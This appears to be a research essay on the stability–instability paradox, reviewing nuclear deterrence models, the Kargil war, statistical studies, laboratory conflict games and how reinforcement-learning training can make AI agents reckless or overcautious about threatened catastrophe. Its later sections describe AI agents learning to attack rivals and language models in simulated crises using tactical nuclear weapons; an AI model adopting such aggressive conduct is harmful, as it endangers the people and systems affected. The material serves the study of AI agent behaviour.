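Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, modelled Snyder's version, in which nuclear war happens only if someone chooses it. Two states are in dispute over something worth 1 in total, and either can start a conventional war. If one does, both decide at the same time whether to launch a nuclear strike. A state that strikes first wins the nuclear war with probability b and can expect to receive

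b − C(1 − b),

where C is the damage it would suffer from a nuclear war if its strike were useless.

Suppose state A holds 0.4 of the disputed prize and could expect 0.5 from a conventional war, so it would like to fight. If C is 5 and b is 0.95, a nuclear first strike is worth 0.7 to A, so A would launch one as soon as fighting began. Its rival knows this and would try to launch first, so neither starts a conventional war. If b is only 0.5, a first strike is worth −2, and A would keep the war conventional. If its rival also has nothing to gain from a first strike, A attacks, because secure second strikes make the war unlikely to turn nuclear.

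Kroenig and Trager concentrate on b, but raising C has a similar effect. If b stays at 0.95 and C rises from 5 to 20, the value of a first strike falls from 0.7 to −0.05, and A can now fight its conventional war. In this model, deadlier nuclear weapons make nuclear war less attractive and conventional war more likely, unless the first strike is certain to succeed.

The model has another equilibrium, in which both states expect any attack to bring an immediate nuclear war, so neither attacks. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have fought many small conflicts. That is a reasonable argument about states, but it doesn't rule out artificial agents settling into such a pattern when trained against each other.

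Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) models Schelling's version. A challenger chooses how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chances if the war stays limited, but also makes the war more likely to turn nuclear. The defender then decides whether to resist and add to the risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war.

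Powell also found that a less stable balance makes large conflicts less likely and small ones more likely. This seems to contradict Snyder's claim that greater stability encourages small conflicts, but Powell uses "instability" to mean a sharper trade-off between force and risk, which can deter a stronger defender from fighting back. Suppose a weak state seizes a strip of land, and its stronger neighbour could retake it with a large offensive worth 40 to the neighbour. If the offensive carries a 1% chance of a war that would inflict a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10 and the neighbour would attack. The weak state expects this, so it doesn't seize the land. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 50, so the neighbour leaves the land in the weak state's hands and the weak state gains by seizing it. Keeping the chance at 1% and making the war five times as destructive would have the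 same effect. Powell thinks this gives weak states a reason to acquire nuclear weapons, since they can then turn a contest of strength into one of resolve.

A strong state can try to avoid the trade-off by looking for low-risk operations that would succeed. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent, but only if the threatening state can carry out the operation without escalating further than it wants to.

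Peter Schram's model in *Conflicts that leave something to chance* gives a more mixed answer. A defender first decides how strong to make its conventional forces, measured by its probability p of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to try to seize something, and the defender decides whether to fight. While they fight, there is a constant risk n per unit of time that the war turns nuclear, at a cost of N to each side. To deter the challenger, the defender must be strong enough that war doesn't pay for the challenger, and also strong enough to be willing to fight. If both sides value the disputed asset at v and pay c per unit of time for conventional fighting, the two minimum strengths are

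- αv / (c + nN) to make war unprofitable for the challenger,
- 1 − αv / (c + nN) to make the defender willing to fight,

where α governs how quickly conventional fighting ends. The defender has to meet whichever is higher. The risk n and the destruction N appear only as a product, so a deadlier nuclear war has the same effect here as a more probable one. Taking v = 4, c = 1, α = 1 and n = 0.01 for illustration gives these results:

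| Cost of nuclear war (N) | Strength needed to make war unprofitable for the challenger | Strength needed to make the defender willing to fight | Strength needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 700 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 900 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,900 | 20% | 80% | 80% |

As weapons get deadlier, the defender at first needs fewer forces to deter the challenger, because the challenger is more afraid of war. Beyond N = 700 the defender needs more forces, because the challenger is already frightened enough and the doubt is whether the defender would fight. If the defender won't field the extra forces, the challenger takes the asset without a fight. Schram expects nuclear risk to help most when both sides care a great deal about the stakes, as they did over West Germany, and to hurt when both care less.

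In this model, greater nuclear risk always makes war less likely, but the wars that still occur may be fought with more force. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for the war to turn nuclear. With the numbers above, the chance of that is 0.25% in a war between equal armies and 0.09% in a war that the defender is 90% likely to win. A defender that expects to fight may therefore send either overwhelming force or very little, so that the war ends quickly. Powell's model rules out using overwhelming force to reduce the risk, because in that model more force always adds risk.

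Schram offers the example of the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which 30,000 troops defeated the revolution in eight days. When Khrushchev's son later asked why the Americans hadn't intervened, Khrushchev answered that "everything happened so quickly that possibly they simply did not have time". India similarly sent at least 40,000 extra soldiers and police to Jammu and Kashmir in 2019, when it ended the region's special status, and Pakistan had few ways to respond. Both cases fit the model, but governments have many reasons to end a revolt or a dispute quickly, as Schram admits about Hungary. Still, the cases show that someone who measures recklessness by the amount of force used could mistake an attempt to avoid nuclear war for indifference to it.

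### Kargil

India and Pakistan are the usual test case for the paradox. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* recounts that they fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971 without settling their dispute over Kashmir. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, had predicted that mutual deterrence would make conventional war between them less likely. In 1999 Pakistani forces occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them but didn't send its troops across the line. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people and wound down after US President Bill Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister to withdraw.

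An Indian government committee concluded that the nuclear tests had left room for conflict below a certain threshold and that Pakistan had exploited it. This is close to what Snyder would have predicted. On his account, Pakistan could attack because nuclear war was very unlikely, whereas Powell argues that it could attack because a large Indian response would have made nuclear war too likely for India to risk. Krepon's account gives some reason to doubt that Snyder's argument applies at all, since it assumes that both sides have a secure second strike, which new nuclear rivals find hard to build.

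Historians can't settle the matter by studying leaders' motives. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two specialists' explanations of why India stayed on its side of the line. S. Paul Kapur cited the Indian army chief of the time, who said the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly rejected this explanation and inferred that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had held India back, while conceding that no incontrovertible public statements proved it. Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to decide between the two explanations on the available evidence.

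Even full access to the records might not show whether nuclear weapons made India and Pakistan more reckless or more restrained in 1999. The two countries had already fought three wars without nuclear weapons. The fourth, smaller war could be a sign of recklessness because it happened, or of restraint because it stayed small. To choose between these readings, we would need to know what the two countries would have done if neither had built the bomb.

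### What the statistical studies found

Researchers have attempted that comparison statistically, using many pairs of states over many years. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war dropped steeply but the states took more risks in smaller disputes, as the paradox predicts.

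Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, disagreed. After accounting for whether a pair of states had fought before, they found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war with each other, and were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. They contrast this with earlier work implying that such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. An estimate that large is suspect because it usually means that one of the groups contained almost no wars. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict when only one side was nuclear, which they attributed to nuclear states acquiring wider interests. But a reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, found that this result depended heavily on pooling all pairs of states.

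Pooling is a problem for Rauchhaus's study too. Most pairs of states have nothing to fight about, and Bailo and Goldsmith complain that a pair like Botswana and Costa Rica counts as much in such an analysis as India and Pakistan. They scored conflict from 0 to 6 by the hostility of each dispute and the deaths it caused. Between 1954 and 2010 the average was 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons, 0.04 for pairs with one nuclear state and 0.25 for pairs with two. States with dangerous rivals have more reason to build nuclear weapons, so we can't conclude from these averages that the weapons made conflict 25 times worse.

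Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control to get a fairer comparison. For each pair of nuclear rivals, they built an artificial pair from a weighted mix of other pairs, chosen so that its history of conflict closely matched the real pair's before the second state got the bomb. They then compared conflict in the real and artificial pairs after that point. India and Pakistan had more conflict than their artificial counterpart after 1990, as the paradox predicts, but China and India did not after 1988, and neither did the United States and North Korea after 2006. The North Korean result is the weakest, because the data end in 2010 and it's debatable whether North Korea had a usable weapon by 2006.

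Kroenig and Trager studied only pairs of states that both had nuclear weapons, from 1950 to 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. Their data contain 624 observations, each covering one pair in one year. Militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war, occurred in 10% of the stable observations and 4% of the unstable ones. After adjusting for trade, distance and other factors, they estimated that stability raised the chance of a dispute by about 950%.

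That estimate describes a small absolute rise, from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year, and both figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.4% for unstable pairs and from almost zero to 3.4% for stable ones. The analysis is based on 46 disputes, many of them involving the same few rivals. Kroenig and Trager considered whether states expecting trouble build more secure arsenals. They found no suitable variable for separating cause from effect, so they relied on indirect checks. In one, they dropped the pairs whose arsenals had developed mainly in response to each other, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, and the association remained.

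One of their measures comes fairly close to testing how much destructive power matters. Its lowest level covers pairs in which one side has fewer than 100 warheads or can't reach the other, and its highest covers pairs in which both have at least 10,000 warheads and three ways of delivering them. Disputes were more common higher up the scale. But the scale combines destructive power with the ability to retaliate, and only the United States and the Soviet Union ever reached the top, so anything else special about their rivalry gets counted as an effect of their arsenals.

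Atwell and Logan (2026) also argue, in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, that earlier studies had mixed results because they left out indirect conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, never fought each other openly, but they backed opposing sides in Angola and Afghanistan. When Atwell and Logan added a measure of such conflicts, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in them. This is probably the best recent statistical support for the paradox, although nuclear powers also tend to be large states with interests in many places, which would give them more chances to fight through proxies regardless of their weapons.

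States did not acquire nuclear weapons at random, and there have been only a few dozen pairs of nuclear states, most of them friendly or indifferent to each other, so a change in one rivalry can alter the overall result. The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence than it seems. The United States and Russia, or the Soviet Union before it, have faced each other as nuclear powers for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war between them had been 1% every year, they would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for that long. At 3% a year, the chance would have been about 10%, and the record of near-misses gives no reason to assume that the true yearly risk was negligible. The record fits the view that nuclear weapons discourage large wars between states that both have them, but it doesn't show whether they increase or reduce small conflicts.

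### What the paradox predicts for agents

Researchers could test whether the paradox applies to AI agents by adding more destructive weapons to the top of an escalation ladder. If it does, agents should choose the most extreme actions less often and moderate ones, such as raids or limited strikes, more often. By Schelling's argument, moderate actions should also become rarer if they carry a real chance of disaster. If the new weapons mainly make agents afraid of being attacked first, extreme actions should become more common.

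The rules of a simulation can determine in advance which of the first two predictions comes true. If all-out war happens only when an agent chooses it, a raid carries no accidental risk, and an agent that trusts its opponent not to choose a suicidal war can raid freely. If the stated rules give each raid a 2% chance of starting an all-out war, agents have no reason to estimate the risk below 2%, however deadly the weapons are. In the example above, that minimum risk was enough to deter the probe at L = 1,000. To test whether the believed chance of escalation falls faster than destruction rises, a researcher should therefore leave that chance uncertain and ask the agents to estimate it at each level of destruction.

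The stability–instability paradox requires moderate violence to be more common than it would be without the largest weapons, so an experiment needs to run the same crisis with and without them. Language models in simulated crises have been more willing to use tactical nuclear weapons than strategic ones, but that doesn't confirm the paradox, because cautious agents would show the same gap. Atwell and Logan's result suggests also giving the agents proxies to arm, because an experiment that records only direct attacks could miss violence that has shifted to proxies.

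## Laboratory experiments with people who can harm each other

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign who is able to harm whom, which they can't do with governments and nuclear weapons. If the groups then behave differently, the difference is probably an effect of the ability to harm. Psychologists were running such experiments by 1960, and the early results seemed to favour conflict spiral theory.

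### Gates on a one-lane road

The best known of these early experiments is the trucking game of the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss (1960). *Resource Dilemma Games* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) describes its rules. Women played in pairs, each running an imaginary trucking company. A player started with $4 and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus one cent for every second the trip took. The main road was wide enough for only one truck, and the players drove it in opposite directions, so if they met, one had to back up. Each could instead take a longer road, but a trip that way lost 10 cents.

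In some pairs, one or both players controlled a gate that could block the other's truck. In other pairs, neither player could threaten the other. Players without gates soon learned to share the road, and on average they made a profit. When only one player had a gate, both lost money on average, though the gate's owner lost less. When both had gates, each lost more than even the player without a gate had lost in the one-gate pairs, because they got into standoffs on the main road while their costs mounted.

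Deutsch and Krauss had assumed that people who can threaten an opponent will do so to make the opponent yield, and that the opponent will take this as hostility and resist or threaten back. Spiral theorists describe a similar mechanism. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that players who were free to communicate did no better than players who couldn't, and that requiring them to communicate helped only when just one player could threaten the other. The paper discusses these results partly in terms of the players' need to save face.

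Other researchers soon challenged the experiment. Mack (1969) points out in *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game* that the players were losing imaginary money, so a long standoff cost them no real money. Borah repeated the experiment in 1963 and concluded that the original result probably came from the length of the routes and other differences between the conditions. Adding electric shocks to Borah's version of the game did not significantly change the outcomes.

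It was also unclear what the gates meant to the players. Ramsey (1974) reports in *Social Psychological Threat Research* that Deutsch later considered the harmful effects avoidable. Players in the early experiments had probably seen threats as illegitimate claims, but might have accepted them from someone with higher status or greater need. Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) removed the longer road, so the players had to deal with each other. Threats on both sides then worked more like signals and could even increase cooperation in the short run.

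The original finding held up in one serious retest. Froman and Cohen (1969) used a different bargaining game, designed to avoid the problems critics had raised, and still found that having threats available made bargaining less efficient. Meeker, Shure and Moore (1964) also found that pairs in which both players used threats earned less than pairs in which at least one player refrained. But this difference seemed to depend mainly on which pairs included people who were already cooperative, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of threats. Meeker and colleagues also concluded that a quick and consistent counter-threat could contain a belligerent player, whereas hesitation made escalation more likely.

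The trucking game has a more basic limitation as a test of destructive capability, which is that it only compares having a weak weapon with having none. A closed gate costs the other player a few cents at a time and can't destroy anything. The experiment therefore shows that a small capacity for harm can cause conflict where there would otherwise have been little, but not what happens when that capacity becomes very large.

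### From having a threat to having a bigger one

Lawler and colleagues directly tested whether the amount of coercive power people have affects how often they use punitive tactics. In two experiments, subjects bargained in pairs by exchanging offers, and could also threaten and punish each other. The researchers varied how much coercive power the bargainers had and whether the two had equal power. The results of both experiments favoured deterrence theory, which predicts that equally powerful bargainers punish each other less as their power grows, and that unequal power leads to more punishment. Because the experiments measured how often people punished each other, they don't show whether the bargainers suffered less harm in total.

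The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the trucking game. Giving people a small capacity for harm may start fights, while increasing a capacity they already have may restrain them. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model similarly has a range of low weapons stocks that is dangerous. The comparison between the games is only suggestive, because the evidence for each effect comes from a different game.

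Earlier experiments on the size of threats gave less consistent results. According to Ramsey, Hornstein (1965) found that people made considerably fewer threats as their power became more equal, even when both could inflict heavy punishment, which agrees with deterrence theory. But Hornstein also found that bargaining was most profitable when threats were small and the two sides' ability to threaten was unequal. A weaker player may give way sooner, which would spare both players the losses from a long dispute. Gumpert (1967) found that people who could carry out punishments as well as threaten them made more threats, became more competitive and reached worse bargains.

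Greater power to punish may also reduce conflict by making the other side obey. Horai and Tedeschi found that people complied more often with a threat when the penalty was larger and when the threat was more credible. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015) studied a gift exchange game, in which one person's generosity gives the other a reason to be generous in return. They confirmed earlier findings that adding punishment can reduce cooperation, but the reduction disappeared when the punishment was more powerful. They found little evidence that the threat of punishment made people spiteful. Fewer punishments may therefore mean that one side forced the other to comply, not that both sides held back. Researchers can distinguish the two by looking at how the sides divided the gains.

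### Striking without anything to win

In all of these bargaining games, people could use threats to get more money. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) removed that motive. Two players accumulate earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on and can never deactivate the aggressor. The aggressor gets no money for attacking, only safety from a later attack.

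Up to 80% of subjects struck, although a player who cared only about money and expected the same of the opponent never would. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of other people's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and found that mutual trust could greatly reduce the hostility.

So the players were mostly wrong about each other's motives, but not necessarily wrong to expect an attack, because an opponent with no malice might strike out of the same fear. This is almost purely the preemptive motive described in the formal models. The weapons in this game are extremely destructive by laboratory standards, so players have a lot to fear from an attack, but the weapons deter very little because a player who strikes first faces no retaliation.

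Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* found a similar result. People sometimes paid to attack because they felt they needed to defend what they had left, even though they would have earned more by staying passive. The presence of a threat could be enough to make them attack, even when it was unreasonable to expect the other player to act on it.

### An arms race with rockets

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added weapons that players had to buy, and a victim could sometimes disable the attacker too. The experiment paired 228 students in Melbourne for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on one "rocket", which took effect in the next round. In any round, a player could also spend AU$1.50 on a strike. The students' instructions used the neutral words "token" and "deactivate".

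The result of a strike depended on who had more rockets:

- If the striker had more, only the victim was destroyed.
- If the striker had fewer, the striker destroyed only themselves.
- If both had the same number, a strike destroyed both.

A player who was destroyed lost all previous lottery earnings, received only 10% of later ones and could no longer strike. The rule for equal stocks represents mutually assured destruction, in which the victim keeps its weapons and retaliates. A first strike by a player with a larger stock is certain to disarm the opponent.

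The researchers compared four versions of the game. In the visible version, both players started with no rockets and could see each other's stock. The hidden version was identical, except that players couldn't see each other's stock. In the unequal version, stocks were visible but one player started with half a rocket, so their stocks could never be exactly equal. The trade version was the same as the unequal one, except that the players also bargained over AU$7 in each round.

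| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Unequal | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Unequal with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the visible version, nobody struck while the stocks were equal, so the 12 pairs that stayed level throughout by buying rockets in every round remained at peace. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Thirteen of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as one player led by one rocket. This fits the formula in the first section, where the damage from retaliation stops mattering once a first strike is certain to succeed.

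The players themselves determined whether they stayed level, so part of this contrast may reflect differences between the players. Comparing the visible and unequal versions avoids that problem because the researchers imposed the imbalance. Strikes were more common in the unequal version, though with so few pairs the difference was only just significant.

Equals who stayed at peace still spent heavily on weapons. In visible pairs where nobody struck, each player spent an average of AU$10.38 on rockets. Each could have won at most AU$40.80 from the lotteries over the whole game, so the rockets took at least a quarter of their lottery winnings. Neither player would have needed rockets if both had trusted each other.

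### Why hiding the weapons helped

Some pairs in the hidden version were as unbalanced as those in the visible one, but the players didn't know it. In 16 of the 29 pairs, one player had more rockets at some point and could have struck safely, yet none of these pairs ended in a strike. All three strikes were between players with equal stocks and destroyed both sides. One of those players later said it had been a mistake.

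Even a small doubt about how many rockets the opponent has can be enough to deter a strike. Suppose a player has AU$20 in lottery earnings and thinks there is a 10% chance that the opponent has at least as many rockets. A strike then carries an expected loss of AU$2 from those earnings, plus the AU$1.50 fee. If the player can see that the opponent has fewer rockets, the risk to the earnings disappears.

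In the hidden version, players are afraid to strike because they are unsure whether their own attack will work. Uncertainty has the opposite effect in the model of strategic risk, where players are afraid to wait because they are unsure how the opponent reads the situation. An experiment that hides information from AI agents would need to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

Secrecy didn't stop people from arming, since average spending was almost the same in the visible and hidden versions. Among people who bought rockets in these versions, 82% gave answers afterwards that the researchers classed as wanting insurance or security. Fewer than 5% said they bought them to strike.

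Those answers explain why people armed, but not necessarily why they struck. A player who is one rocket ahead in the second round, and expects the opponent to keep buying, might have to spend another AU$11 to stay ahead for the rest of the game, while a strike costs AU$1.50. Striking may therefore be cheaper as well as safe, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge this possible motive. Spite seems likely in three of the 13 strikes in the visible version, which came in the last round, when the player who was ahead had nothing left to fear.

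Extra rockets also don't make a strike more destructive, since a player one rocket ahead does the same damage as a player ten ahead. Abbink and colleagues suggest a version in which destructive power rises smoothly with the number of weapons. That would come closer to testing the effect of deadlier weapons.

### A large lead and a small one

Most of the unequal pairs that stayed at peace had a wide gap between the players. Seven of these nine pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 pairs with a strike were only half a rocket apart when it happened.

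The evidence that a clear lead is safer than a narrow one is weaker than it looks, because the second figure is partly a product of the rules. Nine players struck in the first round, when no purchase had yet taken effect and the gap had to be half a rocket. Only six of the 12 later strikes came when the gap was that size. The pattern still fits Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result that a large imbalance can reduce the fear of being attacked first.

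In four of the 21 cases, the player who started behind eventually overtook the other and struck. The player with the early advantage in those cases had neither attacked nor bought a rocket in the first round, and lost everything as a result. Other weaker players may have provoked an attack by trying to catch up. Eight players with the initial advantage waited before striking, and in five of those pairs the weaker player had already bought at least one rocket.

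*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied this danger in a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, a rising power offers a declining power a deal, which the declining power can accept or fight. Between the stages, the rising power becomes more likely to win a war. Preventive wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising power could commit to its promises, when the players could communicate, and when they played repeatedly. When fighting was very costly, such wars almost disappeared under some conditions. This last result directly supports deterrence because it concerns the cost of war itself rather than which side is ahead.

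### When peace is worth more

Among unequal pairs, trade cut the share with a strike from 70% to 27%. In each round, the two players had 60 seconds to agree on how to divide AU$7, and if they failed, they kept their lottery earnings. An even split gave each player AU$3.50, AU$0.10 to AU$1.80 more than the lottery would have paid. A strike ended these gains for both players, so trade raised the value of staying at peace.

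The sums are small for such a large effect. The bargaining also gave the players friendly contact in every round, which may have built trust regardless of the money. The design can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the contact, because pairs that bargained successfully always got both.

The study does give some evidence on extortion. In this setting, at least, players rarely gained better terms from their weapons. A player with more rockets could have demanded most of the AU$7, but players usually split the money evenly, and in the peaceful pairs only four of 228 negotiations failed. In one analysis, each additional rocket was associated with a demand about three cents higher, but that result was only marginally significant.

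Expectations about the future also mattered in a more recent experiment. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) had pairs divide a sum of money over 21 periods while strength shifted steadily from one player to the other. Either player could accept an equal split or pay to challenge, which wasted part of the money and divided the rest according to strength. The sum grew by 1,000 tokens per period for some pairs, shrank by 1,000 for others, and stayed at 20,000 for the rest. It averaged 20,000 in all three cases.

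Conflict was most common when the sum was shrinking and least common when it was growing. Selfish and fully rational players would have challenged in the same periods whatever happened to the sum, because all the payoffs within a period rose or fell together. So people, like language models, can react to changes in payoffs that standard theory treats as irrelevant. An experimenter who gives people or AI agents deadlier weapons should avoid making their prospects look worse in other ways at the same time.

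### When power is cheap to acquire

Many experiments fix how much power people have, but outside the laboratory people can gain power during a conflict, for example by fetching a gun when they are losing an argument. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize asked whether aggression still deters people who can easily become stronger. They expected aggression to deter people when extra power was expensive and to provoke retaliation when it was cheap.

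The game is a version of chicken. Two people compete for 50 points, and each chooses to challenge or defer. If only one challenges, that player gets all 50. If both defer, each gets 15. If both challenge, they fight, and the winner gets 50 while the other player loses 100. Before each round, a player can buy a higher "power rating" for that round. Each player has a 50% chance of winning a fight if their ratings are equal. Otherwise, the player with the higher rating has a 75% chance.

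A fight between equals is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 points on average, so it's better to defer to a challenger and get nothing. A stronger player can expect 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, before subtracting the price of the extra power. Fighting isn't worth it if the power costs 25 or 75 points, but it becomes worthwhile if the power costs 10, because the player comes out 2.5 points ahead on average, provided the opponent hasn't bought power too.

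The first experiment compared prices of 75 and 25 points, and the second compared 25 and 10. The table shows how likely people were to challenge a partner, depending on what that partner did when they last met.

| Price of extra power | Partner had deferred | Partner had challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 58% | 46% |
| 25 (first experiment) | 73% | 70% |
| 25 (second experiment) | 60% | 55% |
| 10 | 85% | 70% |

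At 75 points, people were less willing to challenge an aggressive partner than a deferential one, as deterrence theory predicts. At 25 points, the difference was not statistically significant. At 10 points, people were again less willing to challenge the aggressive partner, contrary to what Benard and colleagues had expected. People were not significantly more likely to challenge an aggressive partner at any of the three levels, so the experiments showed no sign of revenge.

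For the overall level of conflict, though, the effect of cheaper power was closer to recklessness than to restraint. When the price fell from 25 to 10, people challenged both kinds of partner more often. The increase was 25 percentage points against partners who had deferred and 15 against the others. Aggression seems to deter at the lowest price mainly because people became so much more willing to exploit partners who looked harmless.

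Here too, "power" means a better chance of winning. The loser always pays 100, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the loser paid 1,000. The results are relevant to agents that can easily gain an advantage, which may be a common situation for software that can copy itself or acquire new tools.

### Small stakes and human fears

The partners in Benard and colleagues' experiments were computer programs, although the subjects believed they were playing with other people in the room. This let the researchers control exactly how aggressive each partner was. But because the programs didn't react to what the subjects did, two players could never provoke each other into escalating aggression. The researchers excluded 19 of the 211 participants because they had become suspicious about the procedure.

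Everyone in those experiments received $15, though they thought their points would affect their pay. In the rocket game, people played for real money and earned AU$31.50 on average. Larger payments might not change the average result much, since in most bargaining and gambling experiments higher stakes mainly make people's choices less variable. But a university can't offer payments large enough to resemble the loss of a city. Abbink and colleagues say that deactivating another student is cruel by laboratory standards but isn't the same as annihilating a country. These experiments therefore give better evidence about the effects of balance, visibility and the chance of retaliation than about what changes when serious harm becomes catastrophe.

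Laboratory rules also make threats easier to recognize. In the rocket game, players know exactly what a strike does and who can make one. Ramsey warns that people outside the laboratory have to interpret vaguer messages and may disagree about what situation they are in. Two AI agents that meet on a network could have the same difficulty, especially if neither knows what the other can do.

The larger uncertainty is whether AI agents share the fears that drove these results. In the rocket game, players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would buy no rockets and never strike. People bought rockets and struck, largely because they were afraid of each other. A program trained only to maximize its own earnings might learn to leave its opponent alone, or it might learn to strike first because its training partners did. A language model could imitate the fear described in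 its training text. Researchers have begun to test such models in similar games, where each player chooses whether to attack or wait.

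## How training could make an agent respond to a threat

The students who played the rocket game already knew what it meant to lose everything, but an agent that learns by trial and reward starts without that knowledge. A threat can restrain such an agent only if the threatened loss affected its scores during training or if the agent can infer the loss in some other way.

### A catastrophe that never happens in training

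Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each attack, but one attack in 1,000 sets off a catastrophe that loses it 10,000 points. An attack is worth 1 − 10 = −9 points on average, so the agent should stop attacking. If it attacks 500 times in training, however, there is a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) that it never sets off the catastrophe. In that case, every attack will have earned a point, and training will make attacks more frequent. Raising the loss to 10 million points would make no difference, because the agent would still never experience it in training.

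The other 39% of agents also misjudge the risk. An agent that meets one catastrophe in 500 attacks will see an average result of −19, about twice as bad as the true average. If it then stops attacking, it gets no more experience to correct that estimate. Agents with identical weapons could therefore leave training either reckless or overcautious, depending on luck.

If about one attack in 1,000 causes a catastrophe, an agent has to attack about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of experiencing one. That's easy in a game that a computer can play millions of times, but the number rises as catastrophes become rarer. If the chance is one in 10,000, an agent that attacks 500 times has a 95% chance of never experiencing one. Designers can avoid this problem by making the catastrophe smaller and more common in training. A loss of 100 after one attack in ten gives the same average loss per attack,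 and the agent will almost certainly experience it.

An agent may also anticipate a loss it has never suffered. If it knows the rules and can plan ahead, it can work out what would follow an attack. If it can read its opponent's code, it may find an instruction to retaliate. But many planning agents learn their model of the game from past play. If no catastrophe occurred in those games, the model probably won't predict one.

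### How training can hide the size of a loss

Even an agent that experiences the catastrophe may not learn how bad it was. One reason is reward clipping, in which programmers limit rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to +1, to keep learning stable. A loss of 10 and a loss of 10,000 then both count as −1. In the example, an attack would appear to be worth 0.998 points on average, so the agent would keep attacking however many catastrophes it experienced.

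Some training methods for language models have a similar effect. They generate a group of attempts, subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divide by the standard deviation. If one attempt out of 16 ends in catastrophe and the others all score the same, the bad attempt's adjusted score is about −3.9, whether it scored 100 or a million points below the others.

A second problem arises when the agent's destruction ends the game and the designer adds no penalty for it. The agent then loses only the points it would have earned in the rest of the game. If an agent earns 1 point per step in a 1,000-step game and is destroyed at step 900, it loses 100 points, whether the weapon could destroy one city or all of them. If the agent instead loses a point each step, as in games that reward finishing quickly, it avoids losing 100 points by being destroyed at step 900.

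Discounting is the third cause. Most training programs give later rewards less weight, often by multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay. A guaranteed loss of 10,000 points that comes 1,000 steps after an attack then counts as 0.43 points, less than the 1 point the attack earned. In the formal models, peace was harder to keep among agents that gave little weight to the future, and a discount rate chosen for technical reasons can have the same effect.

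### An agent that can remove its rival

One early experiment varied how much harm a weapon did. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. Each agent moved around a small grid, earned 1 point for each apple it collected, and could fire a beam at the other agent. Two hits removed that agent from the game for a fixed number of steps. Neither agent gained or lost points directly from a hit, so the only reason to fire was to get more apples.

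The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent hit by the beam was removed. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. Aggression therefore rose with the harm an attack did, as it did among the evolved creatures in Bejjani and colleagues' study. When training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

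As with those creatures, the greater harm also increased the reward for attacking, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore a threatened loss. Suppose one apple grows every 10 steps and the agents share them equally. Removing the rival for 10 steps gains the attacker half an apple, and removing it for 100 steps gains five. The victim loses as much as the attacker gains, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the threatened loss from the effect of the reward. A better experiment would keep the removal time fixed and vary how many points an agent loses when hit.

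Leibo and colleagues also matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones to find out what kind of game they were playing. When the game posed a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none. Each agent therefore had reason to fire out of both greed and fear.

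Patience made these agents more aggressive, the opposite of its effect in the formal models. Firing takes time now and brings extra apples later, so agents that gave more weight to the future fired more. Patience helps deterrence only if the loss from fighting comes later than the gain. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more in this game. The researchers' explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by hunting together, cooperation was harder to learn than acting alone, and larger networks made agents cooperate more.

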